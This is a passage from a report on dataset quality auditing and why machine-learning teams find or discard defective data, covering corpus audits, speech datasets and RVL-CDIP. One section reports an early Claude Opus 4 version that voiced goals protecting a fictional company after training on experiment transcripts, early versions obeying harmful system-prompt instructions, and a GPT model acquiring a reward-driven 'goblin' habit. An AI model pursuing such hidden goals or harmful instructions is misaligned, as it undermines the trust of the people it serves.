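| WikiMatrix, English pairs | Matched Wikipedia sentences | 10,435 | 25% |
| CulturaX | Web scrape | 4,793 | 7% |
| Wikimedia, Italian pairs | Scrape of Wikimedia text | 346 | 88% |
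| OLDI Seed, English and Italian pairs | Human translation | 6,193 | 99–100% |

NLLB, named after Meta's No Language Left Behind translation project, is by far the largest collection and had the lowest share of usable text. In HPLT 3.0, most of the noise was text in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. HPLT's own readers had found little wrong-language text in most of the languages they sampled, but that is weak evidence about a language like Lombard. In Glot500, several of the wrong-language lines were Romanian car advertisements.

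CulturaX failed because 93 percent of its sampled text was boilerplate, almost all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stops. None of the sample was in the wrong language. The 2021 audit counted boilerplate as correct, so the same sample would have scored 100 percent under its rules. The shares in the two audits are therefore not directly comparable, and the older ones may overstate the quality of corpora with a lot of template text.

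The scrapes probably contain more good Lombard than the hand-made collections do. Twelve percent of HPLT 3.0 would be about 190,000 examples, about thirty times the size of OLDI Seed. But nobody can reliably pick them out, which is why Signoroni and Rychlý call such corpora arguably unusable. The 1 percent for NLLB is based on a single good pair in the sample, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

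Two hand checks of the same corpus can also disagree. In 2021, volunteers rated 13 percent of WikiMatrix's English–Lombard pairs correct, boilerplate included. On the same basis, the 2026 figure would be 31 percent. The 2026 audit used a version with 10,435 pairs, while the 2021 version had 43,790, which may explain much of the difference. The choice of rater may explain some of it too. Both audits found most of the text unusable.

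Signoroni and Rychlý used a classifier to sort the valid Lombard text by spelling system, and found no text in Eastern Lombard spellings in OLDI Seed, which was translated by people. OLDI Seed is therefore clean but badly suited to building a translator for Brescia, where the local language is Eastern Lombard.

### Speech that people recorded on purpose

Defects are also common in data that nobody scraped. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited three public collections of recordings paired with text, the kind of data developers use to train and test speech recognition. Volunteers write, record and review the sentences in Mozilla's Common Voice. For FLEURS, professional translators translated Wikipedia sentences into 101 languages, and native speakers read them aloud. VoxPopuli contains speeches and transcripts from the European Parliament.

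The Google team measured properties such as clip length and the share of each recording that was speech. Native speakers of about 40 languages also checked 100 random examples per language.

VoxPopuli was largely clean. In 35 of Common Voice's languages, half the clips were shorter than four seconds, because many of the supposed sentences were single words or short phrases. All the Zulu recordings came from one person. In the Danish part of FLEURS, less than half of the audio was speech, partly because the speakers were too far from the microphone. Software can find faults like these in any language.

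Finding other faults required someone who knew the language. FLEURS labels one set of recordings as Cantonese, but a classifier found no written Cantonese in any of the set's 3,120 prompts. Nearly 90 percent were in Standard Written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin. A speech recogniser trained and tested on this set can score well while writing Standard Written Chinese instead of the Cantonese its users expect, because the test data contains the same mistake as the training data.

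Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Only 65 percent of the Common Voice set labelled Nynorsk was Nynorsk, and the rest was Bokmål, mixed or impossible to assign. Lau and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on Bokmål and found a word error rate of 24 percent on the FLEURS Bokmål set and 49 percent on the Common Voice set. Most of the extra errors were spelling differences between the standards, so the higher rate reflects the spelling mismatch more than how well the system recognises spoken Norwegian.

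The worst case was Taiwanese Southern Min in Common Voice. Its 21 hours of audio contained only about ten hours of speech. Most entries were single words or short phrases written in both Chinese characters and Latin letters, but the speakers had read each entry aloud only once, so the text did not match the audio.

Lau and colleagues asked the contributors why they had included both scripts. They said that most speakers do not read or write the language well and that those who do prefer different scripts, so including both let more people take part. This was a sensible way to recruit speakers, but it spoiled the data for training. Such faults were most common in languages without an official standard, which fits the clean result for VoxPopuli, since nearly all its languages have one. Many languages in Common Voice and FLEURS remain unchecked.

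### A benchmark read from end to end

All of these audits relied on samples, but *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports on a dataset that people had read in full. RVL-CDIP, released in 2015, contains 400,000 scanned pages sorted into 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. The pages come from an archive of documents that US tobacco companies had to disclose in lawsuits. The dataset became the standard test for software that classifies documents. Of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 used it as their only classification test, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8 percent.

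The original release never defined the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions before anyone could say which labels were wrong. Seven undergraduate volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure of. About 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong, and roughly half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories. The error rate was 1.5 percent for resumes and 31 percent for letters. Most of the mislabeled letters that fitted another category were memos. Other people might distinguish letters from memos differently, so the total partly reflects the new definitions.

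The dataset had other defects:

- **Copies.** At least 35.2 percent of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Larson and Leach included pages that used the same form with different details filled in, since the layout largely gives away the type of document. Their software missed about one pair in six in a hand-checked trial and reported no false ones.
- **Personal data.** They found 15,956 pages with sensitive personal information, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Nine people had searched for it by hand, because commercial detection tools missed up to 30 percent of the pages with Social Security numbers and did not look for most of the other kinds of information.
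- **Stamped codes.** Lawyers had stamped an identification number on about 92 percent of the pages. A classifier that used only features of these codes, and never saw the rest of the page, was 69 percent accurate. Chance would give about 6 percent.

After Larson and Leach corrected the labels in RVL-CDIP, left the copies out of the test and erased the codes, all 13 models they retrained scored higher than before, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Correcting the labels raised scores more than removing the copies and codes lowered them. The best model, LayoutLMv3, went from 94.8 to 96.5 percent. Larson and Leach point out that the top published models often differ by less than a point, so the original RVL-CDIP cannot show which is best.

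Errors in the test labels also hid the harm done by errors in the training labels. When Larson and Leach corrected only the test labels, LayoutLMv3's score fell slightly, because it had learned the mistakes in the training labels. On the pages with a changed label, it gave the original wrong label 76 percent of the time. On 1,002 newer pages from other sources, it got 83.7 percent right when trained on the original labels and 97.2 percent when trained on the corrected ones. Almost all of that gain came from handwritten pages. On RVL-CDIP's own test, correcting the labels raised its score by only 2.7 points, so a team that looked only at the benchmark would have greatly underestimated the harm.

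Software could not have replaced the readers here. A common method for finding label errors trains a model on the data and flags labels that differ from its predictions. On the test pages, it caught at most 23 percent of the wrong labels because the model had learned the same mistakes.

Larson and Leach do not recommend abandoning RVL-CDIP, because no comparable benchmark exists, and they have released a corrected version. They think almost none of the defects could reasonably have been discovered in 2015, since the defects began to matter only as models' error rates approached that of the labels. That is hard to accept for the Social Security numbers, which were just as visible in 2015.

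They report that the audit took seven people about two years, which they give as a reason most benchmarks cannot be audited routinely, and argue that checking takes far less effort while a dataset is being built. A sample would have measured the error rate nearly as well. Three years earlier, Larson's team had checked 16,000 of the training pages and estimated that 8.1 percent of the labels were wrong, and the full reading found a comparable rate of 9.0 percent. But the sample could not supply the corrected labels that improved the retrained models.

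## Why teams notice defects late

Many of the faults that auditors found in released corpora were obvious once somebody opened the files. Teams often don't open them, or read only a few lines, because they usually judge training data by training a model on it and looking at the score. They get that score only after paying for the training, and it is a poor way to detect most defects.

### What a score can show

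A model's score depends on the training data, the model's size and design, the settings of the training run and the test itself, so a team can't tell from a low score alone which of these caused it. When the score is good, the team has little reason to check the data.

*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes talkie, a language model meant to know nothing after 1930. To separate the possible causes of a low score, its developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus. The twin scored higher. Dropping questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests. The developers suspect that poorly converted scans and the different subject matter of old texts explain the rest, but the scores don't show how much each contributes. Most teams don't have a twin because it requires a second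 training run.

A small defect can also disappear into the average. Suppose a bad part of the corpus harms the model only on a share *w* of the test questions, and lowers its accuracy there by *d* percentage points. The overall score then falls by:

*w* × *d*

If *w* is 2 percent and *d* is 25 points, the score falls by half a point, or five more wrong answers on a test of 1,000 questions. For a model that gets about 80 percent right, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so a different choice of questions could easily move the score by more than the defect does. For half a point to equal two standard errors, the test would need more than 25,000 questions. The team would also need to know the score of a model trained on clean data. If the test has no questions in the affected area, as with the small languages that the builders of multilingual corpora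 never tested, *w* is zero and the score doesn't move.

Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, interviewed 19 machine-learning experts about how they build labelled datasets. No two followed the same procedure, but all expected to build and revise the data over several rounds. The paper calls for a measure of data quality that does not depend on a model. Without one, a team first learns how good its data is after training a model on it. That delay is tolerable when another round takes a day, but a team training a large language model gets few rounds.

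### How closely practitioners look

Around the end of 2023, Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed ten people at Google who worked on data for the company's language models (*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, 2024). All ten called data quality their biggest challenge, but they had no shared measure of it, and data that one person considered high quality could seem poor to another. All ten judged data by scanning a handful of examples in a spreadsheet, and seven also wrote their own analysis code. They knew this was a weak method, and several thought other people used better tools.

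One interviewee described reading the first ten examples and then perhaps some in the middle. This is a poor sample because, in a file merged from several sources, the first ten examples may all come from one source.

The model developers in the group said they looked at training data only when the model's output surprised them. One said they assume the data team has fixed everything, and go back to the data only if they train a model and "it doesn't look right".

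Ten half-hour interviews at one company can't establish how common these habits are, and most of the interviewees did not work mainly on web-scale corpora. *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reuses the same interviews and adds a later study in which 12 practitioners tried two prototype tools. It describes a shift towards having a language model summarise a dataset first, so that people read individual examples only where they need detail. This saves a lot of reading, but a summary of what is typical in a dataset may well leave out a rare defect.

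In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues surveyed 61 people who build or study systems that generate text, and interviewed 18. Of those surveyed, 71 percent said that training datasets always or often need evaluating, and 87 percent said the same of test datasets. Zhou and colleagues add that such evaluation rarely happens, but the evidence for this is thinner, since the survey figures describe what people think should happen. They cite an interviewee who wondered who was in charge of validating all these datasets, and was sure that harmful items slipped through because nobody looks at data of that size.

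In the same survey, some 77 percent of respondents always or often read their system's output themselves, though only 38 percent of those regularly used a formal method. Most respondents (62 percent) agreed that the quality of the output depends mainly on the training data, and 59 percent always or often reused datasets made for another task, which makes checking the data more important. The respondents were mostly researchers, largely working on English, and Zhou and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and social media. The survey also predates most of today's commercial language models.

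A team with only one dataset in its language has less reason to look for faults in it, because it has nothing to switch to. Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024), in *Building Better*, surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who between them worked on more than 70 languages with little data. The three write that researchers on these languages often use any dataset they can find and seldom examine its quality. This is their own judgement, which the survey did not measure, but the answers suggest why it might be true. Among respondents who had taken up a language because its existing resources fell short, 78 percent complained of scarce data and 58 percent of unrepresentative data, but only 25 percent complained of poor annotation. That could mean that most labels are good, or that few people have checked them. Respondents also found it hard to recruit fluent speakers on the usual crowdsourcing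 sites.

### Losing track between stages

Checking one stage more closely does not help much if the fault arose at another. One of the Google interviewees said that many teams contribute pieces to a training set and that nobody really reviews them, because nobody can. Gopinath and colleagues heard similar accounts in 2026 from 16 practitioners in nine organisations. The newer systems have made the problem worse.

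Driving software used to consist of separate modules for recognising objects, planning a route and controlling the car. An engineer could inspect each module's output and see where an error began. Newer systems use a single model that turns camera images directly into movements of the car, which one participant called the "pixel to torque" problem. When the car does the wrong thing, the cause may be the images, the training data or the model's internals, and the team has no intermediate results to show which. Engineers have to diagnose the fault by experiment, changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. In one case, a car favoured one direction because its training set had an uneven mix of regions.

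Sometimes the fault is in what the data leaves out. A product owner who worked with crash records explained that the most severe impacts destroy the recording hardware in the car. A team could study 10,000 crashes and think it understood them, yet be missing the 10 percent that account for 95 percent of fatal accidents. Checking the records would not reveal the problem, because every record could be correct. To notice it, someone has to know both how the recorder works and what the analysts intend to do with the data, and usually different people know these two things.

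Earlier interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues traced such failures to neglected data work. Gopinath and colleagues found them even in organisations with mature data practices, which suggests that greater care within each team is not enough. But nine of the 16 participants worked in automotive and safety-critical AI, most of the others did not build foundation models, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks. The study is good evidence of how defects spread through a large engineering organisation, but weaker evidence about web-scale corpora.

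Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from about three dozen interviews, mostly with people they found through the code-sharing site GitHub. They attribute most of the quality problems they catalogued to missing tools, organisational difficulties or developers' limited knowledge. Their catalogue covers whole software systems, so it includes many problems that did not start in the data.

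### How developers of language models found out

For large language models, the best evidence comes from developers who have described their own mistakes. In 2025 Marin, a project that builds language models in public, found that its 32-billion-parameter model had been training on material from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The material came from a cached copy of a ready-made data bundle. The team noticed it during the "cooldown", the last phase of training, when developers make smaller adjustments to the model and use higher-quality data. The team also found a fault in the data shuffling during this phase. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team cleaned the data, changed the shuffling method and reran the cooldown. It did not have to repeat the earlier training because the bad data belonged to the last phase.

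Anthropic found a defect in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data, the first and largest body of text the model learned from, because the model's output was strange. The model's 2025 system card, which covers its behaviour and risks, describes an early version that sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken company. When a tester asked how it was and started its reply in a particular format for written reasoning, the model went on to list goals that included protecting Jones Foods' interests.

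Jones Foods came from experiments that Anthropic had published, in which researchers told a model a fictional story about its own training. About 150,000 transcripts of those experiments ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the story. Each transcript was an accurate record, but the missing context made the collection harmful. Anthropic trained the model on further examples, which removed most but not all of the behaviour. It judged a wider effect on the model very unlikely, but could no longer rely on tests based on those experiments. It also began adding marker strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out.

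Testers of the same model found that early versions often obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up the model. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.) Anthropic did not think this was the only cause. Nobody could have found the omission by reading the data the model did receive.

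OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder fault that took months to trace. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few odd metaphors asked colleagues to check for "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. The company did not find this especially alarming, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin".

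OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal, an automatic grade that the model is trained to raise. The signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher grades to answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. Developers also reuse models' answers as fine-tuning data, which can spread a habit well beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company removed the signal and filtered its data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model, and OpenAI added an instruction to discourage them.

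One answer from the vintage model talkie revealed a defect in its training data. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that the model knew Franklin D. Roosevelt had been president from 1933. That fact would be harmless in most corpora, but talkie's was supposed to contain only text from before 1930, so the answer proves that later text got in, though not how much or from where.

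In the Jones Foods, goblin and Roosevelt cases, the developers had a word to search for. They would not have had one if the defect had made the model slightly worse at everything. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent defects with conspicuous symptoms, and they omit any that developers were unwilling to disclose.

### The case for waiting

Some late discovery is reasonable, because teams learn which defects matter partly by training models on the data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that filtering web text too aggressively can make a language model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suggests that a filter's score is only a proxy for quality, so selecting very hard for a high score eventually selects for something else. A team that removed everything that looked bad could therefore end up with a worse model. The paired training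 runs for FineWeb2 guarded against this.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 also supports some tolerance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes how the company estimated the damage from the filter bug that had left test data in the corpus. For each benchmark, the researchers made a clean version by removing any question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter. They compared the model's scores on the full and clean versions. If the model had memorised a test, it should score lower on the clean version.

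The method flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed when the flagged questions were removed. In three reading tests it flagged over 90 percent. In every overlap the researchers inspected in those tests, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions or answers, so the model could not have memorised the answers from the passage. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score was 3 points lower without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

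This evidence has since weakened. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that filters based on shared runs of words miss reworded test questions. When they compared texts by meaning instead, they found that contamination was still widespread in the training corpus of Olmo 3, an open language model. OpenAI's "clean" versions would have the same problem.

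A rare defect can also matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately added copies of a test to the pretraining data of small models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. With a single copy of the test in the corpus, the models reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for any amount of training on the clean corpus. Longer training on fresh data diluted the effect, so a small contamination may matter less in a long run, but a team that doesn't know about the copy can't tell whether the run was long enough.

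The argument for waiting comes down to costs. Suppose a check costs *c*, a serious defect is present with probability *p*, the check would find it with probability *q*, and finding it late costs *L* more than finding it early. The check is then worth doing if:

*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Checking a random sample of thirty documents takes less than an hour (*c*) and is very likely to reveal a defect that affects one document in ten (*q* is close to 1). If one corpus in ten has such a defect, an hour's check saves time on average when late discovery would waste more than ten or eleven hours, as it would in almost any large project. Few teams could justify a full reading like that of RVL-CDIP before knowing whether the labels mattered, but teams have little excuse for not checking any documents at all.

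It also assumes that a team can repair the damage later. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, but a model can learn a repeated error as if it were a rule, as the document classifiers did with RVL-CDIP's mistaken labels. The effect of personal data is even harder to undo. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants, who worked on decentralised AI, gave the example of a straight line fitted to data about several people. European law lets a person demand that their record be deleted, but deleting the point doesn't move the line, which still predicts that person's value. Refitting a line takes a moment, but retraining a large language model takes much longer.

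## How teams come to give up a dataset

Once a team knows that its data is defective, it has to decide whether the data is still worth using. Much of the evidence on how teams make that decision comes from one set of interviews, reported in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners by phone or video between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly in Nigeria. They built systems whose mistakes can hurt people, such as software for detecting cancer, assessing loans or spotting landslides. Just over half worked at startups.

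### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". The effects build up as technical debt, the extra work a shortcut leaves for later. Of the 53 practitioners, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent two or more in a single project.

These percentages are shares of people, not projects, and the researchers recruited participants through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts. The figures are good evidence that cascades were a common experience in this kind of work, but they don't show how likely a typical project is to have one.

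The researchers sorted the cascades by cause. Some people described more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause | Share of practitioners | Triggers | Impacts | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | Clean training data but messy live data; little preparation for volatile conditions | Harm to the people the system should help; complete model failure; abandoned projects | Poor performance after deployment |
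| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Reliance on technical skill to interpret data; a rush to a first working version | Harm to the people the system should help; costly repeat work | Poor performance; late consultation with experts |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Misaligned incentives; partners who know little about data; a view of data work as non-technical | Costly repeat work; a move to another data source; quitting the project | Poor performance; worn-out relations with partners |
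| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | Neglect of the value of documentation | Discarding part or all of a dataset; wasted time and effort | Manual review of examples, mostly by "chance" |

The physical cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. In India, a camera watching for traffic violations failed if the weather moved it slightly. Models for detecting eye disease had learned from spotless images and failed when real ones had specks of dust.

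In an anti-poaching project, also in India, patrollers told the developers that the model was predicting attacks by poachers in the wrong places. Most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Developers in such projects often decided by themselves whether to correct values, merge datasets, discard data or start collecting again, although they lacked the subject knowledge to make these decisions. They may therefore have discarded some good data.

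Rewards conflict because the people who collect the data often gain nothing from doing it well. A US wildlife researcher needed a location every five minutes, but the field workers often forgot to reset their GPS app, so it recorded one every hour and the data was useless for the model. In an Indian healthcare project, 25 to 30 percent of doctors' recordings were too short to analyse. That team went back to the doctors and explained why the length mattered, which is possible only while the team can still reach the collectors.

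### What missing notes cost

Poor documentation is the only one of the four causes of cascades for which Sambasivan and colleagues list discarding data as a main impact. Only 11 of the 53 practitioners described a cascade with this cause, too few to support a comparison between countries.

A practitioner working on medical robotics in the US lost four months of data collection because the records lacked metadata and collaborators had changed the schema without understanding the context. Metadata here means notes on how, when and with what equipment someone collected the records. A schema is the agreed layout of the records, such as which field holds which measurement. If someone changes the schema midway and nobody writes that down, the team still has the numbers but doesn't know what they measure.

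Another practitioner, who worked on criminal justice systems in India, needed to know when the data had been collected, because the time of year affected it. That information was often missing, so the team had to reject data that might have been relevant. A clean-energy developer in the US instead assumed timestamps for power plant data, and ended up with plant records that did not match the satellite images.

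Two people working on aquaculture in the US had a better experience. They had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean environment, so they planned in advance how to look after the data and took detailed field notes. When they later diagnosed a fault in the data, a note of the time of a lunch break saved a large part of the dataset. Sambasivan and colleagues don't describe the fault, but presumably the note let the team tie it to one stretch of the recording and trust the rest, instead of doubting the whole dataset.

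Poor documentation can now also rule out a dataset for legal reasons. European data protection law requires a lawful basis for using personal data, which a team can hardly show if it doesn't know where the data came from. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU, held between April and December 2025. The practitioners still tended to work on data quality reactively, often because of an audit. Four of the 14 were legal or compliance staff at audit companies, so the sample may overstate the role of audits.

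### Keep, clean, replace or discard

A team with a defective dataset can keep it, clean it, replace it, or discard it without replacing it. The choice depends mostly on how much good data the dataset contains, whether anyone can tell the good items from the bad, and whether the team can collect the data again.

Suppose a team paid €50,000 for 100,000 recorded sentences, or 50 cents each, and then finds from a sample that only 40 percent of the transcripts match the audio. The team needs 30,000 correctly transcribed recordings.

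Cleaning is easy if a script can detect signs of bad clips, such as a forty-word transcript attached to a three-second clip. If the script keeps 90 percent of 40,000 good clips and 5 percent of 60,000 bad ones, the team is left with 36,000 good clips and 3,000 bad ones, so about 92 percent of the remaining clips are good.

If the bad clips look just like the good ones, somebody has to listen to them. Let *c* be the cost of checking one clip and *g* the share of clips that are good. Finding one good clip then costs:

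*c* / *g*

At 10 cents a check, each good clip costs 25 cents if 40 percent of the clips are good, which is half the price of a new recording. If only 10 percent were good, each would cost €1 and the whole dataset would contain only 10,000 of them, so the team should drop the dataset and record new sentences. The two options cost the same when 20 percent of the clips are good.

The calculation leaves out the €50,000 because the team has already spent it. That money can still affect the decision, because someone has to explain the waste to whoever paid. The team may also be unable to get more money. Sambasivan's interviewees, especially in India and Africa, found it hard to get clients and funders to pay for good data even the first time.

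Two recent projects caught bad data because the defects left visible signs. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes an early model trained on about 40,000 rows whose transcripts did not match the audio closely enough. The model learned to invent fluent text instead of writing down what it heard. The team added checks on words per minute and on how well the text and audio line up, and reports no hallucinations in any later evaluation. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes a set of mathematics problems in which some questions looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong answers. The team kept only problems with a worked solution, which removed the suspicious group without anyone having to check every answer.

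A sign of a defect can also be misleading. For the *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (2026), a team scored how well each transcript matched its audio, listened to clips at several score levels and set a cut-off that excluded 23.6 percent of the short clips from a later stage of training. The team points out that difficult audio and overlapping speech also lower the score. Some of the excluded clips probably had correct transcripts and contained the kind of speech that a recogniser finds hard.

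Replacing only the bad part of a dataset can be better than discarding all of it. SemCor is an old English corpus whose labels give the meaning of words in context, such as whether "bank" refers to money or a river. Standard systems trained on it had been stuck at 79 to 83 percent for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a frontier language model to relabel the corpus and retrained three of these systems without changing anything else. Their scores rose by several points on test sets the model had not relabelled, so SemCor's sentences were still usable. Models can now relabel a corpus cheaply, so fewer teams should have to abandon data because of its labels than in 2020. Relabelling can't help if the underlying text or recordings are bad, and the models may introduce their own mistakes.

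Sometimes a team drops data that has nothing wrong with it. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested each category of training data separately for a model that reasons in more than one language. It left out medical examples because they improved the score on clinical questions but lowered it on every other test. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) excluded one dataset when training its first model because the data lowered the score on a standard test, but used it for the second model, which the data harmed less.

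### Two datasets dropped after a hundred readings

Research papers occasionally describe a decision to drop a dataset in enough detail to follow. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) wanted to test whether a model's explanations help people make better decisions. They started with 53 published datasets and looked for tasks that had a real use, realistic inputs, some difficulty for people and serious consequences for errors. Six datasets qualified. In two of them, LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, the task is to judge whether a public statement is true, given a handful of reports about it.

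When the team read examples from LIAR-RAW, it found cut-off sentences, needless repetition and text in which every form of "to be" had become "be", perhaps because of a processing error. One researcher then read 100 random items and judged 38 acceptable. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between about 29 and 48 percent, although another reader might have judged the items differently. The team found similar problems in RAWFC, though it gives no count, and excluded both datasets.

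The team also tried to separate good items from bad ones automatically using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text should score higher, but the scores barely matched the reader's judgements, so the team could not use them to clean the data. It had four other datasets and had built nothing on these two, so it lost little by dropping them. The main text covers the decision in two sentences that identify the datasets only by code numbers, and an appendix gives the names and reasons.

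The team excluded a third dataset, UKP-Snopes, because it did not suit the task. In real use, nobody has a fact-checker's report on a new claim, so a model would have to rely on other articles. The team's model had an F1 score of 74.1 with the report but 29.2 with only the articles that the report linked to, so those articles evidently didn't contain enough information.

### A million rows that no patient would say

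*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) gives a franker account of a project in Rwanda to build a classifier that would judge the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Software assembled the first corpus, a million rows in four languages, from 184 short phrases. Someone who didn't speak Kinyarwanda had written the phrases from English medical terms.

When a Kinyarwanda speaker finally read the Kinyarwanda text, they found that the sentences were grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. They followed English word order, sounded too clinical and avoided the borrowed words that people use, such as "malaria". The test data was also faulty, because every row of one evaluation set used a phrase that also appeared in the training data. A file had correctly recorded this overlap since the pipeline was created, but nobody had read that field. Bayizere calls this kind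 of failure "recorded but unread" and counts thirteen cases of it in the project.

The speaker rewrote the phrases as full patient statements, and Bayizere built a new corpus from 165 of them. That was as many as the project could manage, because the sentences have to come from people, whereas its software can generate a million rows in 130 seconds. Discarding the original million rows lost almost nothing of value, because they had never contained such sentences. The new corpus also fails the project's own rules, which call for 3,000 distinct sentences. This is a single case, reported with unusual candor. Bayizere worked alone, no clinician has checked the labels, and only one speaker has reviewed the text.

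### How builders of web corpora decide

A web corpus covering hundreds of languages can lose one without much effect on the rest. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose which languages to drop from a corpus built from Common Crawl. Their classifier had found text in 498 languages. Two of the researchers split the languages between them, partly by which scripts they could read, and looked at 20 documents in each. They kept a language if most of the text plausibly belonged to it. If the noise looked filterable, they wrote down how to filter it; otherwise they marked the language for removal. They also removed languages with hardly any documents.

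The team eventually dropped 79 languages and published its notes on all of them. It wanted to avoid overstating how many languages the corpus covers, which the 2021 audit had warned against as "representation washing". On a second look, five of the collections turned out to be in a different language from the one on the label, so the team kept the data and renamed the collections or merged them into the right ones.

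Twenty documents is a small sample. If 40 percent of a language's documents were good, a random sample of 20 would still contain ten or more good ones about a quarter of the time. But the check took little enough work to run on every language, whereas a more thorough one would have taken too much.

Builders also reject whole sources or ready-made datasets. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes how researchers read documents in 22 languages from four groups of crawls to decide which to use in their next release. Newer Common Crawl archives contained unnatural text about half as often as the other three groups. The team behind the small language model *SmolLM2* (2025) found existing datasets for mathematics, code and instruction-following too small, too low in quality, or both, so they built new ones.

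Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, considered 59 datasets for fine-tuning a model that businesses could use, and excluded 45. Most of the excluded datasets contained text generated by commercial models whose terms forbid using their output to train competitors. Others had unsuitable licences or too little documentation to establish their provenance. The team treated any mention of a commercial model in a dataset's description, code repository or paper as evidence against the dataset. Datasets whose makers said how they had produced the data were therefore easier to exclude than datasets whose makers left that out, as long as the rest of the documentation looked complete.

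### The datasets nobody counts

Nobody has counted how many datasets teams drop in private. The practitioners in the 2020 interviews mostly worked on applied projects, and 74 percent had collected data from scratch, so their experience is weak evidence about teams that download a web corpus. They described past projects, and the pandemic kept the researchers from watching them work. People may also remember a dataset they spent four months on better than one they dropped after an hour's reading.

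Published accounts have a different bias, since they come from teams that had a finished product to write about. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, complains that published reports "only show what worked". If a project ended along with its dataset, the team would probably not publish a report.

### Why teams keep data they know is bad

In the worked example, a team that can't collect its data again can't compare the cost of checking old recordings with the price of new ones. Some projects in the 2020 interviews were in this position because their data came from work, such as underwater expeditions and road safety surveys, that was too expensive to do more than once. A developer working on landslides told Sambasivan and colleagues that they did not always have the "selectable capability" to discard poor examples, because there were so few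 to begin with.

Some errors are impossible to correct. A developer in India who worked with insurance claims said that the company had wrongly accepted or rejected 10 to 15 percent of past claims. Nobody can decide those claims again, and two assessors might disagree about them anyway. The developers can either train on the historical decisions, errors included, or have no training data.

Keeping noisy data can also be the better choice. An Indian healthcare developer said that lower-quality images often made a model more robust, because it learned to ignore the flaws. Kudugunta and colleagues kept languages that looked noisy, reasoning that large models can learn from very few good examples. Filters can also throw away good text that is hard to replace. *KréyoLID* (2025) searched the documents that FineWeb2's filters had rejected and found enough usable text to nearly double the Haitian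 and Mauritian Creole collections.

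## Why known problems are seldom reported

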